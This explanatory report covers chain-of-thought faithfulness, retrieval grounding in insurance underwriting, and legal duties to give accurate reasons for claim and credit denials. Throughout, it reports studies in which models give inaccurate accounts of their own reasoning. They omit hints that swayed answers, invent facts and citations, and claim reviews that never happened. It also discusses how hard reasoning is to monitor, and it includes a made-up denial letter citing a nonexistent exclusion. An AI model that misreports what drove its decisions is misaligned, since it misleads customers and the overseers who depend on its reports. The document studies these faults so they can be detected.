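| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

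Newer models have replaced all of these. The test checks for only one kind of unstated influence, a lean toward yes or no, and its thresholds are strict, so the 0.04 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 99.96 percent of the reasoning was faithful.

Some of the flagged pairs might arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts a model recalls, so its reasoning is faithful to different facts each time. In the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs involved changed facts alone, such as a different release date for the same film. But in about 18 percent, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which differences in recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the lean in a model's internal activity before it began to reason.

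More reasoning did not always help. With a 1,024-token thinking limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one response without a definite answer on 27.1 percent of the questions. With a 64,000-token limit, that fell to 6.5 percent, but the share of flagged pairs rose slightly. Reading the responses, the researchers found questions that the model had declined for lack of information under the lower limit but answered yes or no under the higher one, using invented reasons.

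An insurer could adapt the test by asking the model whether Maple Street Market's grocery area is below 5,000 square feet and, separately, whether it is 5,000 or more. The correct answer to both questions is that the area is not in the file. Answering yes to both or no to both would show that the model was guessing, but one yes and one no would prove little, because guesses can also be consistent.

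A correct answer can also come with reasons that do not support it. On one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to find every whole number n for which an equation has solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then ruled out all larger values "after careful examination of the constraints". Its answer, n = 1, was right, but the response contained no such examination. A sentence like "I have reviewed the full application" is equally weak evidence that a review took place.

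### Whether the reasoning or the answer comes first

A model may already favor its final answer before it writes the first step of its chain of thought. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions, most of which tested commonsense or analytical reasoning. The study recorded the probability a model gave to its eventual answer before any reasoning and again after each step. If the probability hardly moves, the reasoning may only be justifying a choice the model had already made.

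The results depended on how developers had trained the model. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, changed their initial answer in 65 percent of cases. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did so in 25 percent and full reasoning models in 24 percent, although the reasoning models' changes were more often corrections.

Reasoning can change a model's answer without being faithful, and it can be faithful even when the model has already settled on an answer. Researchers tested this by adding cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X." In some distilled models, the reasoning made the suggested answer more probable without mentioning the suggestion, which was an important cause of the answer. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the suggested answer was already highly probable at the start, and the reasoning did mention the cue.

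Other work also distinguishes reasoning produced after the conclusion from unfaithful reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warned that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful, though it has more ways to go wrong. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reported that when models strongly favored an answer from the start, they mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak.

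Unfaithful reasoning can also lead to invented facts. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it started to reason, then altered that activity to push it toward a wrong answer. In the reasoning that followed, the model sometimes made up facts to fit the imposed answer and sometimes stated true facts from which the answer did not follow. The Maple Street case with both faults could arise in much the same way, with the broker's note pushing the model toward an answer.

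### What newer models leave out

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports giving 11 models multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to wrong answers, in December 2025. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step thinking, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5 percent. But these figures include trials in which the hint had no influence on the answer, and in those trials a faithful rationale could leave it out.

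*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) avoids that problem by counting only cases where a hint changed the answer. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases. In earlier tests with the same kinds of hints, the rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Small differences between models may not mean much, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

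Many systems show users only the final answer, which reveals less than the model's thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the thinking mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5 percent. The study searched for keywords, so a mention in the thinking does not prove that the model described the hint as a reason. Still, the broker's note could easily appear in the thinking and be missing from the rationale the underwriter sees.

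These findings do not make stated reasons worthless. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help to predict what the models will do. It gives a second model a question, the first model's answer and a slightly changed version of the question, and asks it to predict the first model's new answer. The benefit of the explanation is

Simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

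For Maple Street Market, the changed versions could have grocery areas of 4,900 and 5,100 square feet, each with and without the broker's note. A predictor that had read the rationale should predict that the decision changes at the limit and stays the same when the note is removed. Those predictions would be right if the area decided the case and wrong if the note did.

A positive gain shows that explanations contain useful information on average, but any particular explanation may still be incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for identifying answers to distrust than for certifying answers as correct. An underwriter can send back an acceptance if its rationale has an obvious flaw, but the lack of an obvious flaw is not enough reason to approve it.

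Developers' own reports only partly help a buyer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their models' written reasoning. It recommends five disclosures, including faithfulness scores. Each disclosure had been made by at least one developer, but no developer had made all five. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

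### Citations added after the answer

Some systems deliberately ask for the answer before the reason. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a short answer copied from the supplied text, followed by one to three sentences explaining why it is right. Because a model writes its tokens in order, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. It may still correctly describe what the model computed earlier, but it is not a record of that computation.

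A system can add citations in the same way. Suppose it accepts Maple Street Market because of the broker's note, then searches for support and finds the 5,000-square-foot rule and the shop's area of 2,667 square feet. Both sources are real and support the claims they are cited for, so an underwriter can use them to check whether the shop qualifies, but they do not show that the system consulted either one before it decided.

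A log that records the order of events would help, because passages found after the decision cannot have contributed to it. If the search came before the decision, the passages may have contributed, and the insurer would need to change them and run the application again to find out.

### Descriptions of things that were never there

A model may also give reasons based on an input it never received. Suppose the owner's floor plan fails to upload, but the system still prompts the model to confirm the grocery area from the attached plan. An answer that begins "The plan shows" is then ungrounded, even if the figure that follows is sensible.

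Mehta's control experiment suggests that a prompt can encourage models to report hints that aren't there. Mehta instructed models to look for hints and state what they found. In 220 trials without hints, the models reported one 68.2 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, because the program that counted reports searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which could also appear in a denial that there was a hint. When hints were present, the instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points.

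A correct description does not prove that the model received the input, either, because the image-reading models in *Composition, Not Conversation* sometimes answered correctly before receiving the evidence. Software can easily catch a missing file, though, by confirming that the floor plan is in the model's input before asking about it.

### People also rationalize

Human underwriters also give reasons that did not determine their decisions. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people why they preferred one item to another. The participants gave plausible reasons that did not reflect how they had chosen. Patients with certain brain injuries confidently give false explanations of their own behavior and believe them. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a person has picked for another,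 and many people then give reasons for choosing the substitute.

An underwriter's written reason does not prove what decided the case, so an insurer that worries about unfaithful reasons from a model should not assume that its staff always give faithful ones. A false reason is not necessarily a lie, whether it comes from a person or a model.

These studies do not show that the two kinds of reason are equally reliable. They are about people's insight into their own choices between real options in front of them. An underwriter who is wrong about why they approved a shop has probably still read its application, and is unlikely to cite a property record that does not exist. If the law requires an insurer to give the actual reason for a decision, an invented reason does not become accurate because people sometimes get their own reasons wrong.

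Follow-up questions also work differently for a model than for an underwriter, who can often remember whether they saw a floor plan or phoned the owner. Mehta asked models after each answer whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4 percent of trials. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had noticed the hints and left them out. But the hint was still in the conversation and the question suggested that there was one, so a model could have first noticed it when asked.

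In one respect, a model is easier to examine than a person. An insurer can run Maple Street Market's application through the model a hundred times with the broker's note and a hundred times without it, then compare the decisions. An underwriter who has read the note cannot judge the application again as if they had never seen the note.

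## What retrieval changes, tested on insurance tasks

Running an application through the model many times can reveal what influenced a decision, but it gives the model no new evidence. Retrieval can supply new evidence, though it can fail at several points between the search and the finished answer, and a fix for one point may not help at another.

| Where retrieval fails | Example at Maple Street Market | What could help |
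|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing useful | The document store has no rules for groceries | Adding the document, or abstaining |
| The search finds the wrong passage | It returns the rules for restaurants | A better search |
| The search finds the rule, but a fact about the applicant is missing | The limit is 5,000 square feet, and no record gives the shop's area | Another source, or a referral |
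| The model receives the evidence but does not use it | The application gives 6,000 square feet, and the model accepts the shop | Checking the answer against the file |
| The answer cites evidence for something it does not say | The answer cites the 5,000-square-foot rule as the source for an area of 3,200 | Comparing each claim with the cited text |

### When the search misses

When the document store has no answer, the search still returns the closest passages, so the model usually receives irrelevant text rather than none.

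Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tested a small model that answered from Wikipedia passages. It scored 86.1 out of 100 when the search had returned the right passage and 54.3 when it had not. On three sets of questions, it abstained only 10 to 13 percent of the time. On one of them, Natural Questions, it scored 35.7 percent and abstained on 11 percent. If both figures are shares of all the questions, it answered about half of them incorrectly.

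Irrelevant passages might make a model less likely to abstain than no passages would, because they give it material for an answer. These figures can't show whether this happens, since the model always received passages.

A wrong passage that looks relevant can be harder to notice than an irrelevant one. UNDERWRITE, the test system in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, contains several editions of the codes that classify businesses by industry. To decide whether an applicant counts as a small business, a model must find the company's code in the 2012 edition, look up whether the limit for that code is on employees or revenue, and compare the company with the limit. The model can directly access only the 2022 codes, so it must convert them to 2012 codes through two other tables. A model that skipped the conversion could quote a genuine entry that doesn't apply to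 the company.

The guidebook in the Brigham Young underwriting study presents a similar risk. It has 16 general requirements and six more for each of 127 types of business. A search for "grocery and cafe" could return a restaurant rule, such as the one excluding restaurants that earn more than half their revenue from alcohol.

### The Brigham Young underwriting study

Richardson and colleagues generated five applications for each type of business, 635 in all, and human reviewers checked the data and the expected decisions. The five scenarios were:

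- Compliant: the application gives all the necessary facts and meets the rules.
- Single violation: the application openly states one breach, such as a cafe that earns 60 percent of its revenue from wine and beer.
- Multi-step: the model must combine facts before it can apply the rule, for instance to work out the grocery area from the total area and the share used for groceries.
- Recoverable: the application omits the decisive fact, but simulated outside records supply it.
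- Irrecoverable: neither the application nor the outside records give the decisive fact, so the correct decision is to refer.

They compared three pipelines. One made a single call to the model, with the application and fixed text from the guidebook in the prompt. The plain RAG pipeline also made one call, but with passages that a search had selected. The third, which they call "Agentic RAG", split the work into stages:

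1. The model accepts clearly compliant applications, rejects direct violations and passes on unclear cases.
2. For an unclear case, it identifies what is missing. If that is a rule, the system searches the guidebook again, and if it is a fact about the business, the system searches the outside records. If the fact is not there either, the case goes to a human underwriter.
3. The model checks whether the decision depends on a figure it must work out, such as a floor area, and returns its reasoning to the first stage for a final decision.

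With GPT-5.2, the shares of correct decisions were:

| | Single call | Plain RAG | Staged checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Single violation | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Multi-step | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Recoverable | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Irrecoverable | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

Plain RAG got five fewer applications right than the single call, which also included guidebook text. The experiment compares ways of supplying evidence and has no condition without evidence, so this result does not show that the guidebook was useless.

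The staged pipeline got 56 more applications right than the single call, and 35 of those were irrecoverable cases. Outside records can't explain those 35, because they did not contain the missing facts. The more likely cause is that one stage had to identify what was missing and could refer the application. The pipeline also correctly accepted all 127 compliant applications, so it was not simply referring everything. It still made the wrong decision on 20 of the 127 irrecoverable cases.

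On those cases, the single call correctly referred 72 applications and plain RAG 68. We would expect plain RAG to refer fewer if retrieved passages made a model less willing to abstain, but a difference of four is too small to support that idea.

The pipeline mattered more than the model. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, the single call was right 73.4 percent of the time, plain RAG 71.5 percent and the staged pipeline 85.1 percent. GPT-4o-mini with staged checks did better than GPT-5.2 without them. The effect of the harness in *AgenticFinBench* is consistent with this. But Richardson and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

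The recoverable cases, in which the decisive fact was only in outside records, are harder to interpret. The study describes the single call and plain RAG as having no access to those records, yet they made the right decision on 80.3 and 85.8 percent of these applications, respectively.

The mix of correct decisions suggests an explanation. Of the 635 applications, 127 should be accepted, 345 rejected and 163 referred. The compliant applications appear to account for all 127 acceptances, which would mean that none of the multi-step or recoverable applications should be accepted and most should be rejected. A model that tends to reject doubtful applications could then score well without the missing fact, but its correct rejections would be ungrounded. The worked example in which outside records make Maple Street Market acceptable would also be unusual for the test set.

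Richardson and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare each rationale with the reviewers' reason for the correct decision. Average similarity was 0.709 for the single call, 0.741 for plain RAG and 0.779 for staged checks. They warn that this measures closeness of meaning, not correctness. In their results, plain RAG had higher similarity than the single call but slightly lower accuracy. A rationale that gave Maple Street Market's area as 3,200 square feet could score almost the same as one that gave 2,667.

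Staged checks took 4.72 seconds per application, compared with 1.64 for the single call. The applications and rules are synthetic, and real submissions would add conflicting records, scanning errors and judgment calls that the guidebook doesn't cover. The advantage on irrecoverable cases is large enough that some of it would probably remain under those conditions, but the exact percentages would change.

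### When a model does not use its evidence

In the multi-step cases, the application contained the facts about the business, but GPT-5.2 with plain RAG still made the wrong decision about a third of the time. Models can also rely on general knowledge of an industry when the documents give a different answer.

UNDERWRITE tested this with 13 models on 300 tasks. Each model worked with a simulated underwriter, played by GPT-4.1, who revealed at most two facts about the applicant at a time. The model could read the fictional insurer's guidelines and query its database. In one type of task, the underwriter asked which other insurance to offer an applicant. The insurer sold only six kinds, including property, auto and cyber insurance.

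GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products outside the guidelines in 58 to 66 percent of these conversations. The researchers call this hallucination, but these were real products that other insurers commonly sell, such as equipment breakdown insurance. The recommendations were ungrounded and would have misled a customer of this insurer. They also led the models to ask the underwriter for information the task did not need.

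The three most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, had low rates of such errors, but newer models have since replaced all three. The count also covers only invented product offerings. The researchers tried to detect hallucinations more broadly, but their detectors kept flagging ordinary reasoning mistakes.

One comparison suggests that the errors came partly from the models relying on general industry knowledge. The researchers gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct answers and asked them to rate how surprising each one was. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost every time when the answer was least surprising, but 66 percent of the time when it was most surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92 to 88 percent. An insurer testing a system should therefore include plenty of cases where its own rules differ from common practice.

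A long answer doesn't mean that the model consulted the documents. On one UNDERWRITE task, GPT-5 Nano wrote more than 7,000 tokens without using a tool and got the answer wrong, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used one tool, wrote fewer than 400 tokens and got it right.

Telling a model to use only its documents may not be enough either. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 submissions and retrieved guidelines, told it not to fabricate facts, and required a source for each risk factor. They report unsupported content in 11.3 percent of 500 cases. In some answers the model cited guidelines that did not exist, and in others it said a property had a monitored alarm system when the submission did not mention one.

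They then added a critic, a second call to the same model, instructed to check every stated fact against the submission. After one round of revision, the rate fell to 3.8 percent. In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no liquor, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first answer recommended cover at the standard rate, and the critic detected the contradiction. Of 30 cases with deliberate contradictions, the system detected 13 without the critic and 27 with it.

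These numbers are less reliable than those from the Brigham Young study. For example, 11.3 percent of 500 cases is 56.5 cases, which is impossible if the figure is a simple count. The paper also reports human underwriters' accuracy as 100 percent by definition in one place and 98 percent on complex cases in another. The Brigham Young study can't confirm that a critic helps, because its staged pipeline added searches and outside records as well as checks.

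### When the source does not support the claim

Legal research tools are the best-known case of unreliable citations in a commercial product. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools that searched legal databases and reported hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent. Their definition of hallucination is wider than the one used here, because it includes incorrect answers and citations to sources that do not support the claim. The tests date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

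A later paper, *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested models on bar-exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered 82.1 percent correctly, but the evidence clearly supported its reasoning in only 61.5 percent of those correct answers. The model worked without retrieval, so the result is not an updated error rate for legal research tools. It does show that accuracy scores can hide weakly supported reasoning in law as well as in finance.

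*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether models match their claims to the right evidence when they explain a financial recommendation. A program chose the best one to three credit cards for a person's spending, and a model explained the choice. For each of 450 combinations of spending profile, goal and model, the model wrote a grounded explanation from the full evidence and an ungrounded one from only the goal, the chosen cards and a short summary.

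The model also listed the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. A program passed a claim only if it met four conditions:

- The cited evidence exists.
- The names are on the list of allowed names.
- Each number exactly matches one in the evidence.
- The evidence is of the right type, so that a claim about which card is better for dining, for example, cites a comparison by spending category.

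| | Claims that passed, ungrounded | Claims that passed, grounded | Passing claims per answer, ungrounded | Passing claims per answer, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.1% | 19.7% | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 40.1% | 0.99 | 4.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 52.1% | 2.36 | 7.15 |

With the full evidence, GPT-4o-mini made about eight claims per answer instead of five. A larger share of its claims failed, but the number that passed also rose. A firm that tracked only the share that failed would conclude that the evidence had made the model worse. The other two models improved on both measures.

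Gupta then returned the failed claims to the models with an explanation of each error. The share of grounded claims that passed rose from 19.7 to 28.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1 to 54.3 percent for Claude, although Claude's passing claims per answer fell from 7.15 to 6.67. After this step, all the evidence Claude cited existed. But 841 claims still failed, all because they cited the wrong type of evidence, an error that a firm would miss if it checked only whether each source existed.

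These failures do not measure how often the model hallucinated. The program rejected "2400.0" when the evidence said "2400.00", and its rules about types of evidence are strict. It could also pass a false claim, because it checked only the names and numbers that the model had listed.

For 150 of the 450 pairs, Gupta asked GPT-4o, without showing it the evidence, to compare the ungrounded explanation with the claims that had passed in the grounded one. On average, its judgments favored the ungrounded explanation, which repeats a pattern from the experiments on readers. However, GPT-4o chose whichever explanation came first 83 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence.

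### Training models to rely on evidence

Checks after the answer leave the model itself unchanged. Tamo and colleagues instead reward a model during training when the evidence supports its written reasoning. A separate model estimates the probability that a piece of evidence supports the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts it:

support = P(supports) − P(contradicts)

The method computes this for each piece of evidence and keeps the value furthest from zero, which it rescales to a number g between 0 and 1. The whole reward is

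reward = format + correctness + 2g

For a multiple-choice question, format and correctness are each 0 or 1. Among answers with the right format, a correct one with support of 0.85 has a g of 0.925 and a reward of 3.85. A wrong answer with the same support gets 2.85. A correct answer that the evidence contradicts just as strongly gets 2.15, less than the wrong one. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the method makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

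On 1,000 heart-disease cases, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's diagnoses that were both correct and clearly supported rose from 31.8 to 61.6 percent, and the share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6 to 2.4 percent. On the bar-exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.7 percent, which is within the margin of error. But the share of its correct answers that were clearly supported rose from 32.8 to 67.6 percent, so the training seems to have changed the model's reasons more than its answers.

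Tamo and colleagues call this last measure "faithfulness", but it shows only whether the evidence supports the stated reasons. A model could accept Maple Street Market because of a broker's note and still receive a high reward if its stated reasons matched the application.

The gains were also smaller when a different model scored the support. The share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 1 to 16 percentage points across five models. Rewarding support also slightly reduced the improvement in overall diagnostic score. Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 37.0 before training to 57.5 with rewards for format and correctness alone, and to 54.5 with the reward for support added.

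Training Gemma 3 27B to imitate good examples reduced its average support from 37.1 to 1.2 on a scale from −100 to 100, so it was no substitute for retrieval. Tamo and colleagues conclude that the model learned the format of a cited answer but not how a diagnosis relates to its evidence.

Cohen and colleagues try to prevent recall from parametric memory. Before training, they replace the names of people, places and organizations with labels such as "PERSON184". The model still learns grammar and reasoning, but has few chances to connect a fact with a name. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

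Without documents, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ordinary text answered 40.3 percent of one set of factual questions correctly, and its counterpart trained without names answered 3.8 percent. With documents, the models trained without names did better. On Natural Questions, training without names raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 35.7 to 44.9 percent and its abstentions from 11 to 19 percent. When the search missed the right passage, the score was 62.7 instead of 54.3. In a version where the model chose when to search, unsupported answers fell from 21.5 to 13.2 percent.

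The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and all of them were trained on far less text than commercial models are. The method might also do little to prevent a model from inventing a floor area for Maple Street Market. A model can learn the usual size of a neighborhood grocery from text without names, which is enough for it to invent a figure of 3,200 square feet. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave numbers in the training text.

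Both methods depend on good sources. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that errors or outdated information in the evidence can carry over into well-grounded answers. If an insurer's document store still contained last year's guidebook, with a limit of 8,000 square feet, a model trained to follow its evidence would classify a 6,000-square-foot grocery as eligible and accurately cite the old rule. A model with more knowledge of its own might flag a document that conflicts with its training data, but that data would not show that this insurer had changed its limit, so someone at the insurer would have to remove the old edition.

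## What insurance and other regulated decisions require of a reason

An insurer that keeps its guidebook current still has to explain its decisions. When it denies a claim, or when a lender refuses a loan, the law often entitles the customer to a reason. The rules vary by country and industry, but between them they make three demands:

- The reason must be true of the case. If an insurer cites an exclusion, the policy must contain it and the facts of the loss must fit it.
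- It must be the reason the firm relied on. A true fact that played no part in the decision does not qualify.
- The firm must keep a record that lets someone else check the reason.

The requirement to give the actual reason resembles faithfulness, but it covers the firm's decision as well as the model's answer. If an adjuster (the employee who investigates and settles claims) makes the decision and a model drafts the letter, the insurer must give the customer the adjuster's reason. If the model decides, the insurer has to find out what led to the answer, which the model's own rationale may leave out.

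### A denial letter with an invented exclusion

Suppose Maple Street Market has bought a policy, and a power surge stops its freezers and ruins $18,400 of food. The shop has already made two claims that year, and a rule in the insurer's software marks every third claim for denial. The policy gives the insurer no right to refuse a claim on that ground. The software sends a language model the owner's name, the details of the loss and an instruction to write a denial letter, but not the policy. The model writes this letter, made up for illustration:

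> We have reviewed your claim for $18,400 of spoiled stock. Exclusion 7(c) of your policy, Off-Premises Power Disturbance, removes cover for spoilage when a surge begins outside the insured building. The utility has confirmed that the surge on March 3 began at its substation, so we cannot pay this claim. You may ask us to reconsider within 60 days.

The letter cites a provision, applies it to a fact and explains how the owner can object, so it could meet every item on a reviewer's checklist for denial letters. However, the policy has no exclusion 7(c), and nobody contacted the utility. The two earlier claims led to the denial, but the letter does not mention them. The claim file contains the letter but not the prompt, the model version or the software rule, so an examiner could not find out how the insurer reached its decision.

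Fixing one of these faults would not fix the others. If the policy did contain a surge exclusion, the stated reason could be true, but the decision would still have been based on the earlier claims. If the model had made the decision itself because of the exclusion it invented, the letter would give the actual reason, but that reason would be false. A complete log would expose both problems, but the letter would still be inaccurate.

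The denial could even be correct, if the owner had neglected the freezers and the policy excludes losses caused by poor maintenance. But the owner would be contesting an exclusion that does not exist, with no chance to answer the maintenance exclusion.

### Which rules bind, and which decisions they cover

A regulator or court can enforce a binding rule against a firm. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets those rules or what its examiners will ask about, but ignoring it is not in itself a violation. Some rules cover every decision of a certain kind, while others cover only decisions that involve automation.

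| | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws on claims settlement | Binding | Claim denials, with or without AI |
| NAIC model act on claims settlement | A template that binds only where a state adopts it | Claim denials, with or without AI |
| NAIC model bulletin on AI | Guidance on existing law | Decisions that insurers make or support with AI |
| NAIC AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Questions for examiners to use | Insurers' AI systems |
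| Regulation B | Binding | Refusals of credit and similar decisions, with or without AI |
| US consumer bureau's circulars on credit denials | Withdrawn guidance | Credit decisions, including those based on complex algorithms |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance | US broker-dealers |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Binding | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with the high-risk duties postponed | Certain uses, including life and health insurance |
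| EIOPA's 2025 opinion | Guidance for national supervisors | Insurers' AI systems outside the Act's high-risk group |

### Explaining a claim denial in the United States

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators write model laws together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under one of these, the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, it is an unfair practice to deny a claim or offer a compromise without promptly giving "a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis" for doing so (NAIC, 1997). Even an insurer that pays must indicate which coverage each payment falls under (PropertyCasualty360, *Unfair Claim Settlement Practices Act*, 2025).

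Most states had adopted the Act by 2011, according to a Claims Journal overview (2011) that also lists a ban on knowingly misrepresenting facts or policy provisions. If nobody at the insurer knew that exclusion 7(c) was invented, the letter might not be a knowing misrepresentation, but it would still fail to give an accurate explanation.

Under the model act, a single bad letter is a violation only if the insurer acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or has done the same thing often enough to indicate a general business practice. Backus and Woodrow (2021) explain in a survey of all 50 states that a commissioner who knows of such violations can take action if it would serve the public interest.

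Automation makes the frequency test easier to meet. If an insurer sends 20,000 denial letters a year and 1 percent of them cite an invented provision, 200 customers receive a false explanation. Whether a regulator would call 1 percent a general business practice is uncertain, but all 200 letters could come from the same instruction and the same failure to supply the policy.

California's version is more explicit about the actual reason. Section 790.03(h)(13) of its Insurance Code requires the insurer to reasonably explain the basis it relied on in the policy, in relation to the facts or the law. The state's claims regulations require denials to be in writing and to list every basis. A denial that relies on an exclusion must refer to it and explain how it applies to the claim. The regulations also require a claim file detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct what happened and when. California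 therefore makes all three demands, whether or not the insurer used AI.

NAIC's *Unfair Life, Accident and Health Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997) also has a section on documenting files. In *Essential Protections in the Claims Process* (2021), the consumer group United Policyholders says policyholders should be able to get a copy of their claim file on request. With a copy, the shop's owner could look for evidence that somebody had contacted the utility. But if the file contained only the final letter, the owner would not learn from it about the rule on third claims.

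The owner might not be able to sue under these rules. NAIC's model regulation for property and casualty claims creates no private right to sue, a provision NAIC describes as clarifying its original intent. The owner could complain to the state regulator, or sue for breach of contract or bad faith.

### What insurance regulators ask about AI

The NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers in December 2023. The bulletin is a reminder that decisions insurers make or support with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the law on claims. Insurers are also expected to have a written program for governing their AI. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, roughly half the states had adopted the bulletin by autumn 2026. Even in those states, if the insurer sent the letter about exclusion 7(c), it would be breaking the claims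 law, not the bulletin.

NAIC has developed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to find out how insurers govern their systems in practice. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026. Some used the supplement in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) warned insurers that participation could be mandatory.

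Version 5.0, which NAIC (2026) released for comment in August, lets regulators ask how an insurer ensures that it can explain models that recommend or make decisions. For high-risk models, they can also ask how the insurer checks compliance with claims-settlement laws. The draft states that its questions about an insurer's AI program create no new requirements for that program. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) likewise notes that the supplement is neither a certification nor a new insurance law.

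The questions are mostly about systems, not individual letters. An insurer could describe its testing, oversight and vendor contracts accurately and still have sent the letter to Maple Street Market. To find the invented exclusion, an examiner would have to compare each denial in a sample with the policy. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators are looking at whether a company can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome, which is closer to that kind of check.

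The working group behind the supplement planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's meeting in November 2026. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) explains that, under this version, examiners consider whether a human reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and enough expertise to judge the tool, and whether the insurer can show that the review works, for example by how often reviewers override the system. Examiners can request documents to corroborate management's answers throughout the exhibits. The working group did not adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed, so examiners use existing examination handbooks to decide when they need corroboration.

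Evidence of human review may be hard to obtain. At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators that the most consistent answer he receives about governance is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversations and has not seen much documentation. He suggested that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged, changed or stopped a result. For exclusion 7(c), a reviewer who received only the draft letter would be in the loop but could not check the letter against the policy.

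### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, US lenders have been subject to a more precise rule about reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers loans to businesses as well as to individuals. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or, in many cases, tell the applicant of the right to request them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

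Suppose Maple Street Market applies for a loan and the lender's model recommends refusal, citing the shop's short trading history. The shop opened only a year ago, so the statement is true. But if the lender reruns the application with a ten-year history and the model still recommends refusal, trading history may not have been a principal reason. Regulation B would then require the lender to find the factors that did decide the case, but not to explain how or why they counted against the shop.

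The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this duty applies to newer methods. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders that use complex algorithms, which, in Krieg DeVault's summary, includes using AI and machine learning in any aspect of a credit decision. The bureau said that Regulation B makes no exception for these lenders, so they may not use a model if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the bureau said that a lender could not choose the nearest item from the list of common reasons on its sample form if that item did not reflect the actual reason.

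The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, as part of its withdrawal of 67 guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau's official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes the circular on algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one on sample forms.

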